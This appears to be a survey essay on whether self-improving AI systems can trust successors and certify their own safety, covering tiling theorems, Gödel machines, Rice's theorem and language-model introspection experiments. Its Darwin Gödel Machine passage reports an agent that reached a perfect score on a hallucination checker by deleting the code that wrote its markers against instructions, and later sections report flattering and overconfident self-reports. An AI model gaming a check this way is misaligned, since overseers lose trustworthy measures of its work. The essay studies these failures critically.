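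It also does not remove the Löbian obstacle. The principle truly describes the reasoner from outside, but to trust a successor of the same design, the reasoner would also have to believe that the principle holds. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents an impossibility result: a reasoner of this kind must give probability zero to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy a version of the principle stated in its own language. This is much like Gödel's second theorem, with "gives positive probability to" in place of "proves".

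### Trusting tomorrow's beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that can be computed, though not efficiently. This reasoner, called a *logical inductor*, gives every sentence of arithmetic a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and revises the prices every day as a slow deductive process proves theorems. By definition, in Levine's summary, no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time and who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by buying and selling sentences at these prices. If the inductor persistently undervalued some easily recognisable kind of true sentence, a trader could make such profits by buying those sentences.

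This condition leads to a form of self-trust. In the long run, the inductor's current estimate of a quantity equals its expectation of its estimate on a given later day. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that it won't estimate a value as low while expecting to estimate it as high tomorrow. A trader could exploit such a difference by buying today and selling tomorrow.

The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is about single sentences. Roughly, conditional on its later price for a sentence φ being above 70%, the inductor now gives φ a probability of at least 70%. This can't hold exactly for every sentence. If the later price for the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be at most 70%" is above 70%, the sentence is false, and trusting that price would be a mistake. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors satisfy a weaker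 property, in which today's inductor has only limited-precision access to the later prices. A price just above 70% then counts only partly as being above it.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the inductor never proves that its later beliefs will be true. The guarantee applies only in the long run, not to any particular day, and Demski and colleagues note that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, so an agent that trusts its future beliefs might still want to change how it will act on them.

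### When an agent sees no gain in changing itself

Demski and colleagues study this question for agents that maximise expected utility. They say one agent *trusts* another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them later. The name comes from tilings, which repeat a pattern across a surface.

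Many agents fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If tails, they pay you $100, but only if you would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses you $10, and an agent should refuse under the two most popular decision theories. An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss to become one that pays.

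*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying. It chooses the act that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, covering every observation the agent might make. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is *fair*, meaning that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, and in a fair world the two do equally well. But they find this result unsatisfying, because the agent plans everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later one.

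Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one act at a time and is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button. It knows whether it is making its first or second choice, but it doesn't remember the first when it makes the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds sure that its other choice is red, it will choose red as well. It would do better to rewrite itself so that it always chooses green.

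To show that UDT 1.0 agents don't strictly prefer to modify themselves, Demski and colleagues make five assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the agent's act for exactly one other observation, and doesn't force further self-modifications.
- Modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then performing the act in question anyway.
- The agent is certain that it chooses its acts by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts it will choose.
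- It is certain that the act it will find best for the other observation is also part of the best pair of acts for the two observations together.
- If it supposes that it will later do "whatever belongs to the best pair", it expects at least as much utility as the best pair would actually give.

The argument then goes roughly as follows. Suppose the agent could rewire itself to do a certain thing tomorrow. This is worth no more than pretending to rewire itself and then doing that thing, which is worth no more than the best pair of acts for today and tomorrow. By the last assumption, the agent can do at least as well by leaving tomorrow's act open, as long as it will then do tomorrow's act from that pair. The agent is certain it will do so of its own accord, so it gains nothing from the rewiring. It never needs to predict what it will do tomorrow, which satisfies the Vingean principle.

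Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. In effect, the agent has to be *logically omniscient* about its options, so that the values it gives them reflect every consequence of what it knows, however long these would take to work out. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues might make this rigorous, but nobody could feasibly compute the probabilities.

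The theorem's protection is also limited. "Does not strictly prefer" allows the agent to be indifferent, and an indifferent agent might modify itself anyway. An agent with harmful goals also has no more reason to change than one with good goals, so developers would have to get the goals right before they could make use of the theorem.

### Relaxing omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the exact assumptions with approximate ones. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε, because the rest of the argument doesn't magnify the error. Mistakes about how it will choose, and about whether its choices will fit together, add further errors in the same way. If the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and learns from the results, then under certain conditions the apparent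 gain from self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero.

The average still tends to zero if self-modification looks very attractive once in the first ten rounds, once in the next hundred, once in the next thousand and so on. Such rare exceptions would hardly matter for most decisions, but here a single one could lead to a permanent self-modification.

The result also needs an assumption to replace omniscience, and each of its three versions uses a different one. In the first, what the agent does after one observation must carry no information about what it does after another. In the second, the agent's usual act must be the best one whatever it does elsewhere. The agent can check this for itself, but it may then settle for a policy that isn't the best overall. In the third, the agent must try every combination of ordinary acts infinitely often, though less and less frequently.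 It doesn't have to try modifying itself, because pretending to is worth the same, but ordinary acts can also be dangerous, such as trying every valve in a chemical plant. All three versions assume that the successor keeps the same system of beliefs, and how to cover a successor with beliefs of its own is an open question.

Demski and colleagues hope to use logical induction to prove a better theorem. One difficulty is that an updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs are more or less arbitrary. They suggest some possible fixes, but expect even the improved results to be "woefully unrealistic".

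### Acting well without a proof

One objection is that nobody needs to prove their own soundness. People change their habits, train their replacements and write software without doing so, and things often go well. Engineers also prove many things about programs without requiring the programs to prove anything about themselves. For example, they could have a small proof checker control the valves and prevent every later version of the control program from modifying it. Someone who trusts the theory T can then conclude that no version will open a valve without a proof of safety. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because that person is reasoning from outside the program.

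This seems right for systems whose developers can keep part of the design fixed. It is less reassuring for an agent that can rewrite any part of itself or build a new machine without a checker, because such an agent needs its own reasons to keep the checker.

Defenders of the research reply that ordinary human confidence may be enough for a few self-modifications but not for very many. If each one has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the agent has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand of them unharmed. To get through a billion with 99% confidence, the risk from each must be at most about one in a hundred billion. It is hard to see how testing or informal argument could justify that much confidence, whereas a proof can cover every case at once.

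The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every change carries a new risk and that nobody repairs the damage. A proof doesn't remove all of the risk either, because a proof that a valve is safe depends on a description of the plant. If the description is wrong, every successor that inherits it will be wrong in the same way. An agent that makes a thousand changes instead of a billion can also tolerate far more risk in each. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* accepts only approximate trust in successors over a limited number of steps.

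Whether errors accumulate depends mainly on whether later versions of the agent correct them. An agent that introduces a bug into its arithmetic will probably notice the wrong results and want to fix the bug. If it accidentally changes its own goals, it may notice that too, but it will judge the change by its new goals and see no reason to reverse it.

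## Whether a machine can certify its own improvements

A machine that rewrites itself needs a way to decide which changes to keep. The part of the system that decides is called a gate. It might require a proof that the new version is better, run tests, or have another program review the change. A machine that runs the gate itself relies on *self-certification*, its own procedure for establishing that it has a given trait. Three papers from 2026 argue that the limits of computability restrict self-certification. Their main theorems are mostly correct but rule out less than the papers conclude.

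### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also include a utility function, which measures how well the machine does over the rest of its life, after accounting for the resources its computations use. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than carrying on as before. When it finds them, the machine switches. The new program may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

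Schmidhuber proves that each switch the machine makes to a changed version of itself is globally optimal in a limited sense. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching for better changes, so the proof also has to show that switching now beats waiting for any change it would find later. The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which isn't quite enough, because consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly. The machine might then prove that a harmful change is useful.

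The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove is one. The Löbian obstacle makes this worse, because the old searcher can't in general approve a new one on the grounds that whatever the new one proves will be true.

Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem doesn't limit the machine to proving trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. A simpler reason is that the machine doesn't have to decide every case. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new version, without calculating exact utilities.

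### Candidates that run the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* asks whether a gate that always answers can accept every improvement and nothing else. In its example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program p outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs the gate on q's own text, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. So q is an improvement if and only if the gate rejects it, which makes the gate wrong either way.

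The paper acknowledges that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Its second theorem goes further by showing that an easier task is also impossible. A search procedure receives the code of a program that lists proposals, and only has to return one improvement on p if the list contains any. The procedure fails on a list that starts with a program q and then repeats p forever, where q runs the procedure on this list and outputs 0 if the procedure returns q, and 1 otherwise. If the procedure returns q, then q is no better than p. If it returns p or nothing, it has missed q, which is an improvement.

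Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. If it tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time, another program can work through all the possible sequences of tosses and give the more likely verdict, which would always be correct. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and whoever writes the proposals may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.

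Time limits do help. If a program scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many proposals, the search procedure can test them all. It also needs a time limit for generating each proposal. The program q can't defeat this procedure because running it would take q more steps than the limit allows.

A gate can also give up completeness and accept only changes that come with a checked proof. As the paper notes, such a gate must miss infinitely many genuine improvements. For this score, though, it misses only improvements on programs that never halt, because accepting one requires a proof that the old program never halts. When the old program halts and outputs 0, every improvement can be proved easily with the record of the new program outputting 1. The loss is more serious for a trait like "never harmful", where the gate will miss some harmless replacements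 even for a plainly harmful program.

### Certifying general intelligence

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI by nine conditions, relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and limits on time, memory and other resources. One condition is breadth, which might require an agent to reach a certain score on at least 95% of tasks drawn from the distribution. Others require it to learn from earlier tasks, judge its own chances of success accurately and obey constraints. A relative definition is sensible because an agent that does well on one mix of tasks may do badly on another.

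Majumdar argues that AGI in this sense is a non-trivial semantic trait, so no procedure can certify it soundly and completely. The paper concludes that no agent can certify its own AGI, and that self-improvement plans that depend on such certification are "ill-posed".

Even if the theorem is right, it doesn't follow that an agent can't certify itself. The corollary about self-certification concerns a procedure that is inside an agent and correct "over all admissible agents". But an agent certifying itself needs to be right only about itself and any successors it is considering.

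The theorem also leaves out the budget. Admissible agents must stay within it, so the proof of Rice's theorem fails here, as it does for time-bounded traits. A fixed budget makes the trait decidable if there are finitely many possible observations and actions at each step. An agent can then go through only finitely many histories within the budget, so there are finitely many ways for an agent to behave. A procedure can work out which of these a given agent follows and look up the verdict in a finite list. An appendix to *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how to calculate an agent's exact expected score when the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions.

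If the budget grows with the length of the task, an agent could use the trick of the clocked machine, running some Turing machine T for as many steps as the task has symbols and failing the task if T has halted. But it would fail only on long tasks, and sufficiently long tasks are rare under any probability distribution. Suppose the agent would otherwise succeed on 97% of tasks, and only 1% of tasks have more than a million symbols. If T halts after a million steps, the agent still succeeds on at least 96%. So if the distribution and the scores are computable, testing enough tasks will determine whether an agent has breadth, unless its success rate is exactly on the threshold.

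A sound theory can sometimes prove that an undecidable trait holds in exactly the cases where it does. Halting is undecidable, for example, yet basic arithmetic proves "p halts on x" whenever it is true and never when it is false. The undecidability of being an AGI therefore does not establish, as Majumdar also claims, that no sound theory can prove "this agent is an AGI" in exactly the true cases.

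Another claim is that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution of tasks can stop an agent from qualifying as AGI. The proof adds a task that the agent fails and gives that task a probability above the permitted failure rate. If the agent may fail on 5% of tasks, the change therefore has to be larger than 5%. A smaller change is enough only if the agent is already close to the limit. Still, a certificate for one mix of tasks may not hold after the mix changes.

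### Whether safety survives the next change

The second half of the paper by Gumbau Mezquita is about machines that change. It represents self-modification as a computable procedure that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next, and makes three assumptions:

- If two programs behave identically, so do their successors.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
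- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

A program *keeps its status* if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. This is a semantic trait because, by the first assumption, it depends only on the program's behaviour. The trait is non-trivial because the silent program has it and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it. Whether a program keeps its status is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem.

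This proof is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know that the current one is. The paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, "safe" means halting on every input, and every successor runs forever on all inputs except possibly 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be. The only hard part is finding out whether the current version is safe, which the conclusion assumes we already know.

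The conclusion does hold for some other procedures. Suppose "safe" means halting on input 0, and each successor responds to every input as its predecessor responds to input 1. The successor is then safe exactly when its predecessor halts on input 1, which is undecidable in general even if we know the predecessor is safe.

Safety can have a lasting certificate even if the system's behaviour is still changing, contrary to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that the behaviour must have stopped changing. Suppose a machine has a gate that admits a new version only if it comes with a proof that the version is safe and leaves the gate as it is. If the first version is safe and the axioms prove no falsehoods, then the second version is safe, and so is every version after it. The machine's behaviour can go on changing forever, and we don't need to know what it will become. The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise unless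 the machine tries to replace the gate.

The theorem doesn't apply to this machine, because none of its safe versions has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but treats this as a loss of generality. Some generality is lost, because the machine has to reject safe changes that it can't prove safe. But if "general" means free to make any change, it is unsurprising that nobody can guarantee the machine's safety, because it is free to make itself unsafe.

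Another objection in the paper is that there is no general guarantee that each new certification will be correct. But the gate only has to check whether a proof is valid, which is decidable.

### Tests instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proofs with tests. They argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

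Their system starts with a single coding agent, a fixed language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. This agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This leniency was useful because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

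The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes were sensible, such as replacing a passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The system improved less when the agent that made the changes stayed fixed, or when there was no archive.

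The gains also carried over to a newer language model and a different benchmark. With the newer model, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. This is good evidence that the changes hadn't merely adapted the agent to the test questions. A later system, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), went from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks, though the SWE-bench gain is only six tasks.

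Nobody could have proved any of this beforehand, because no theory of language models implies that a different editing tool helps. Tests measure the actual system, including effects that its designers don't understand.

### What a higher score can hide

A higher score doesn't always mean a better agent, even when the measurement is exact. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a simple example, shown here with 100 tasks. The first version solves all of them, but slightly too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, so it scores 0. Each new version solves one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong. After 50 changes, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 50, but the number of tasks the program would solve without a time limit has fallen from 100 to 50. None of these programs runs the gate or tries to fool it. The later versions are worse only if slow answers are useful, in which case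 an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the problem.

Scores also vary by chance. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) studied a gate that accepts any update with a higher test score. On average over three benchmarks and two language models, 45.59% of the updates it accepted were no better than what they replaced. With a statistical test that requires stronger evidence, the figure fell to 2.78%, and the agents' final scores were higher on average.

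Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement. If the limit is 5%, the first test may have an error rate of 5%/2, the second 5%/6, and test number k an error rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)). However many tests there are, these rates never add up to more than 5%. Later tests have to be stricter and need more data, but not as much as one might expect. By a formula in the paper, about 2,400 fresh test tasks are enough to give a ten-point improvement a 90% chance of acceptance on the first attempt. On the billionth attempt, about 13,400 are enough. (A one-point improvement takes a hundred times as many.)

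Tests can justify confidence in a very long series of changes, which the usual argument for proofs tends to leave out. But that confidence is about an average score on a fixed distribution of tasks, and it requires that the machine can't modify the gate. If a change makes the machine do something disastrous in one case in a billion, the average will barely move. A proof of safety from correct axioms would cover that case too.

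Proofs and tests are equally vulnerable to a badly chosen objective. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't used. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool, and a hidden checker looked for the same markers in the model's own text as a sign of faking. One agent got a perfect score after two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, but the model still invented results. A proof requirement wouldn't have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with the checker's score as its utility function might well prove that removing the markers was an improvement.

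## What language models know about their own behaviour

A system that improves itself needs some idea of its own weaknesses, and people would like to be able to ask a language model what it will do instead of testing it in every situation. Researchers have tested language models on three kinds of self-knowledge: predicting their own answers, judging whether their answers are right or whether they can do a task, and reporting their internal states. Models show some ability at all three, but they make many mistakes that the theorems don't explain.

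### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask a model for the second character of the answer it would give if told to continue a list of animals. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with its prediction.

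At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. On new sets of prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

An outsider could also learn from such examples, so the researchers trained a second model on the same ones. If the first model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model can. Llama 70B beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama 70B's behaviour by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

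The method did not work for long outputs such as stories, and models struggled to predict even the third word of their answers. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behaviour by computing its answer internally and then working out the property it was asked about. If so, these failures are unsurprising. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its whole network for each, so it can't work out an entire story internally before giving an immediate reply. The obstacle here is the amount of computation that self-simulation requires, not undecidability.

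Later studies disagree about privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that a model might predict itself better than another model does only because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two small models, each trained on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help to predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do, even when the other models are stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but models that don't write out reasoning had it too.

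People usually want to know about broader tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured such tendencies with nine sets of tests, including tests for lying, discrimination and cheating on tasks. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without written reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation.

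| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

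Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI in general, even though the models behaved differently from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliable variation on some tests was specific to the model. The most advanced models did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

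These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its answer to a single prompt within one run, so training can teach it to report some property of that answer. But no single run contains the rate at which the model would give in to pressure across hundreds of conversations.

### Judging one's own chances

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events that it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested calibration on research mathematics. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. Thirteen were already solved or badly stated. The model gave the other 87 an average probability of 61.7%, so a calibrated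 model would have settled about 54 of them, but it settled nine.

The choice of problems probably makes the model look worse than it is, because a list of the problems someone feels most optimistic about will tend to include those whose difficulty they have underestimated. The estimates were also informative. The model settled four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and only five of the other 70.

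The model's main mistake was general optimism about which conjectures it would settle in about three weeks. The task resembles the halting problem, in that no general procedure can tell which conjectures a program will settle, but that limit concerns programs that may search forever. The model's error, measured as the average squared difference between each probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Answering "50%" every time would have given 0.25, and answering "10%" every time about 0.09. Nobody knew beforehand that 10% was the right figure, but a model could learn it from experience without any insight into particular problems.

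AI agents are similarly overconfident about more ordinary tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking them to look for bugs in their work gave the best calibration. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found an average confidence of 77% halfway through long tasks, although the success rate was 31%.

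Training can reduce such errors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured how often an agent gave a higher probability of success to a task it went on to complete than to one it failed, where 50% is chance. After the agent's first action, before it saw any result, the figure was 56%. Training raised it to between 64% and 70%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident as they gained experience within a conversation, but many other models did not.

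### Reporting internal states

A network's *activations* are the numbers its units compute while processing a text. A model's reports about its activations are hard to check, because a model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not the description is accurate. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by changing a model's activations and asking the model about the change.

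To get a pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while it processed a prompt asking whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to answer yes and name the concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't be inferring the injection from its own output.

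"Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" tested whether models can detect a concept that researchers have injected into their internal activations. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time with the best injection settings. In 100 trials without an injection, released Claude models never reported one. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after researchers injected "ocean", then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

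Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the effect in two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When the models name the right concept, it may be because the injection makes that word more likely. Some of the positive answers are also suspect, because with one setting the model reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

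A model might also react to anything odd, whether or not somebody has changed its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when "manipulated prompt" was offered as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues accept that training could probably teach models to make this distinction.

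Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a more specific task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model which. On trials with an injection, three smaller models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They also identified a few attention units that affect whether the model reports a change, and others that affect which position it gives. Zou and colleagues count such reports as introspection even if the model is only detecting an anomaly, as long as the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own states *as* its own, which accuracy alone can't establish.

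### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) relate experiments like these to computability theory. They define introspection as a program simulating its own run for at most T steps. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. They add one procedure that scores the simulated run and another that rewrites the program in response. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with this design.

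The idea of a threshold comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves.

The paper has no new data. It reviews earlier experiments on whether language models can model themselves, simulate themselves, find their own errors and modify themselves, and concludes that they have only partial and unreliable "quasi-introspection". This describes the experiments fairly, but it isn't evidence for a threshold, because that would require comparing systems below the threshold with systems above it. The authors don't think any current language model has been shown to be above it.

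Zhang, Yuan and Zhang offer a proof that the design is necessary, but its assumptions are very strong. The system must receive no copy of its own code from outside and be able to make any edit to any part of itself. Real agents keep their code in files, and can open and edit one file without containing a description of all the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on programming tasks this way, without simulating itself as the definition requires. It still depends on external tests and never changes its underlying language model, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would point out, but a system may not need complete independence to improve a great deal.

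They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for every possible rewrite, whether it is an improvement, and they avoid the problem by evaluating only the first T steps. They then attribute this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle and the stalling of real self-improvement all to the lack of a faithful self-model. This explanation is wrong for the first two. Rice's theorem applies even to procedures that can read a program's entire code, and the Löbian obstacle arises even when an agent can read every line of its successor, so a perfect self-model would remove neither problem. It might well help with the stalling, but neither Rice's theorem nor Löb's prevents a system from having one.

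### Three causes of error

A poor self-report may have several causes, and experiments can partly separate them.

The model may lack access to the relevant part of its own computation. One way to check is to train a simple classifier on the activations at the point where the model answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, changed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is exactly chance. By the end of its basic training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. So the information was there from early on, and the model only later learned to report it. (The classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information, and the model's accuracy was only 37.7% when the researchers made the change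 a few layers later.)

Models may also have learned to describe themselves from text about people and other AI systems. This would explain why their answers about themselves apply equally well to AI in general. It may also explain why they give plausible reasons that aren't the real ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used hints researchers had planted in a prompt but usually didn't acknowledge them in their written reasoning. It notes that people also confidently give false reasons for their choices.

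Finally, a model may have the information and report it inaccurately. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this training may also teach them to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the pattern of activations associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B raised the model's detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Self-reports can also be flattering. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about harmful behaviour, the rates they gave for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

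None of these causes follows from undecidability. A model can lose a habit of denial or learn to report information it already has, and its design determines how much access it has to its own computation.

### Whether an experiment could reveal a limit of principle

Even the lowest test score cannot show that a question about a model's behaviour is undecidable. An experiment contains finitely many questions, and any finite list of questions is decidable, so a better model might have done well.

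A self-defeating prediction is a better candidate. Binder and colleagues tested the prediction and the behaviour in separate conversations, so the behaviour couldn't depend on the prediction. A researcher could instead tell a model to predict whether it will print 0 or 1, and then to print the other digit. Like the box with two lights, a model that follows these instructions will always predict wrongly, however much training it has had. But the researcher would know this in advance, so the experiment would show only whether the model follows instructions.

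Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. A correct description would have to account for the effect of learning it. It would satisfy p = f(p), where f(p) is how the model behaves after learning description p. Several rounds of measurement and training might produce such a description, but this isn't guaranteed. Blandfort and Pawar also mention the simpler option of letting the model look up its record when asked, without training on it.

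## When others can rely on what a machine says about itself

People who use a machine often want to know things about it that they can't easily check themselves, such as whether its latest answer is right or whether it might delete their files. They can ask the machine, but how far they should rely on its reply depends on what comes with it.

A *bare self-report* is a statement a machine makes about itself with nothing to support it. It is evidence only if the machine would have answered differently had the facts been different. A language model that never deletes files might tell you so, but one that sometimes deletes them might say the same because it has learned how careful assistants describe themselves. The introspection experiments give little reason to expect the two models' reports to differ.

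A self-report may also have a *track record*, meaning that people have checked earlier reports like it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows the model scores 90% on algebra tests, which gives him good reason to expect 42 to be right, but he would have the same reason to believe any of the model's wrong answers. He could ask the model to explain its answer, but it may explain a wrong answer convincingly.

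A *certificate* is a proof or other evidence that a simpler program can check. If the answer 42 comes with a valid proof, Bob doesn't need to know whether the model is honest or good at algebra, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Certificates work only for claims that somebody can state precisely. If Bob wants to know whether the model gives kind advice, a track record is probably the best evidence he can get.

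### Checking a proof and finding one

Every line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker can go through the lines one by one, so it always finishes, and checking a proof usually takes far less time than finding it.

Finding a proof is harder because no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable sentence of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by checking every text up to that length. But provability in Peano arithmetic is undecidable, so no such f exists, and even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are too long for anyone to write down. Whoever finds a proof of manageable length can share it, so nobody else has to repeat the search.

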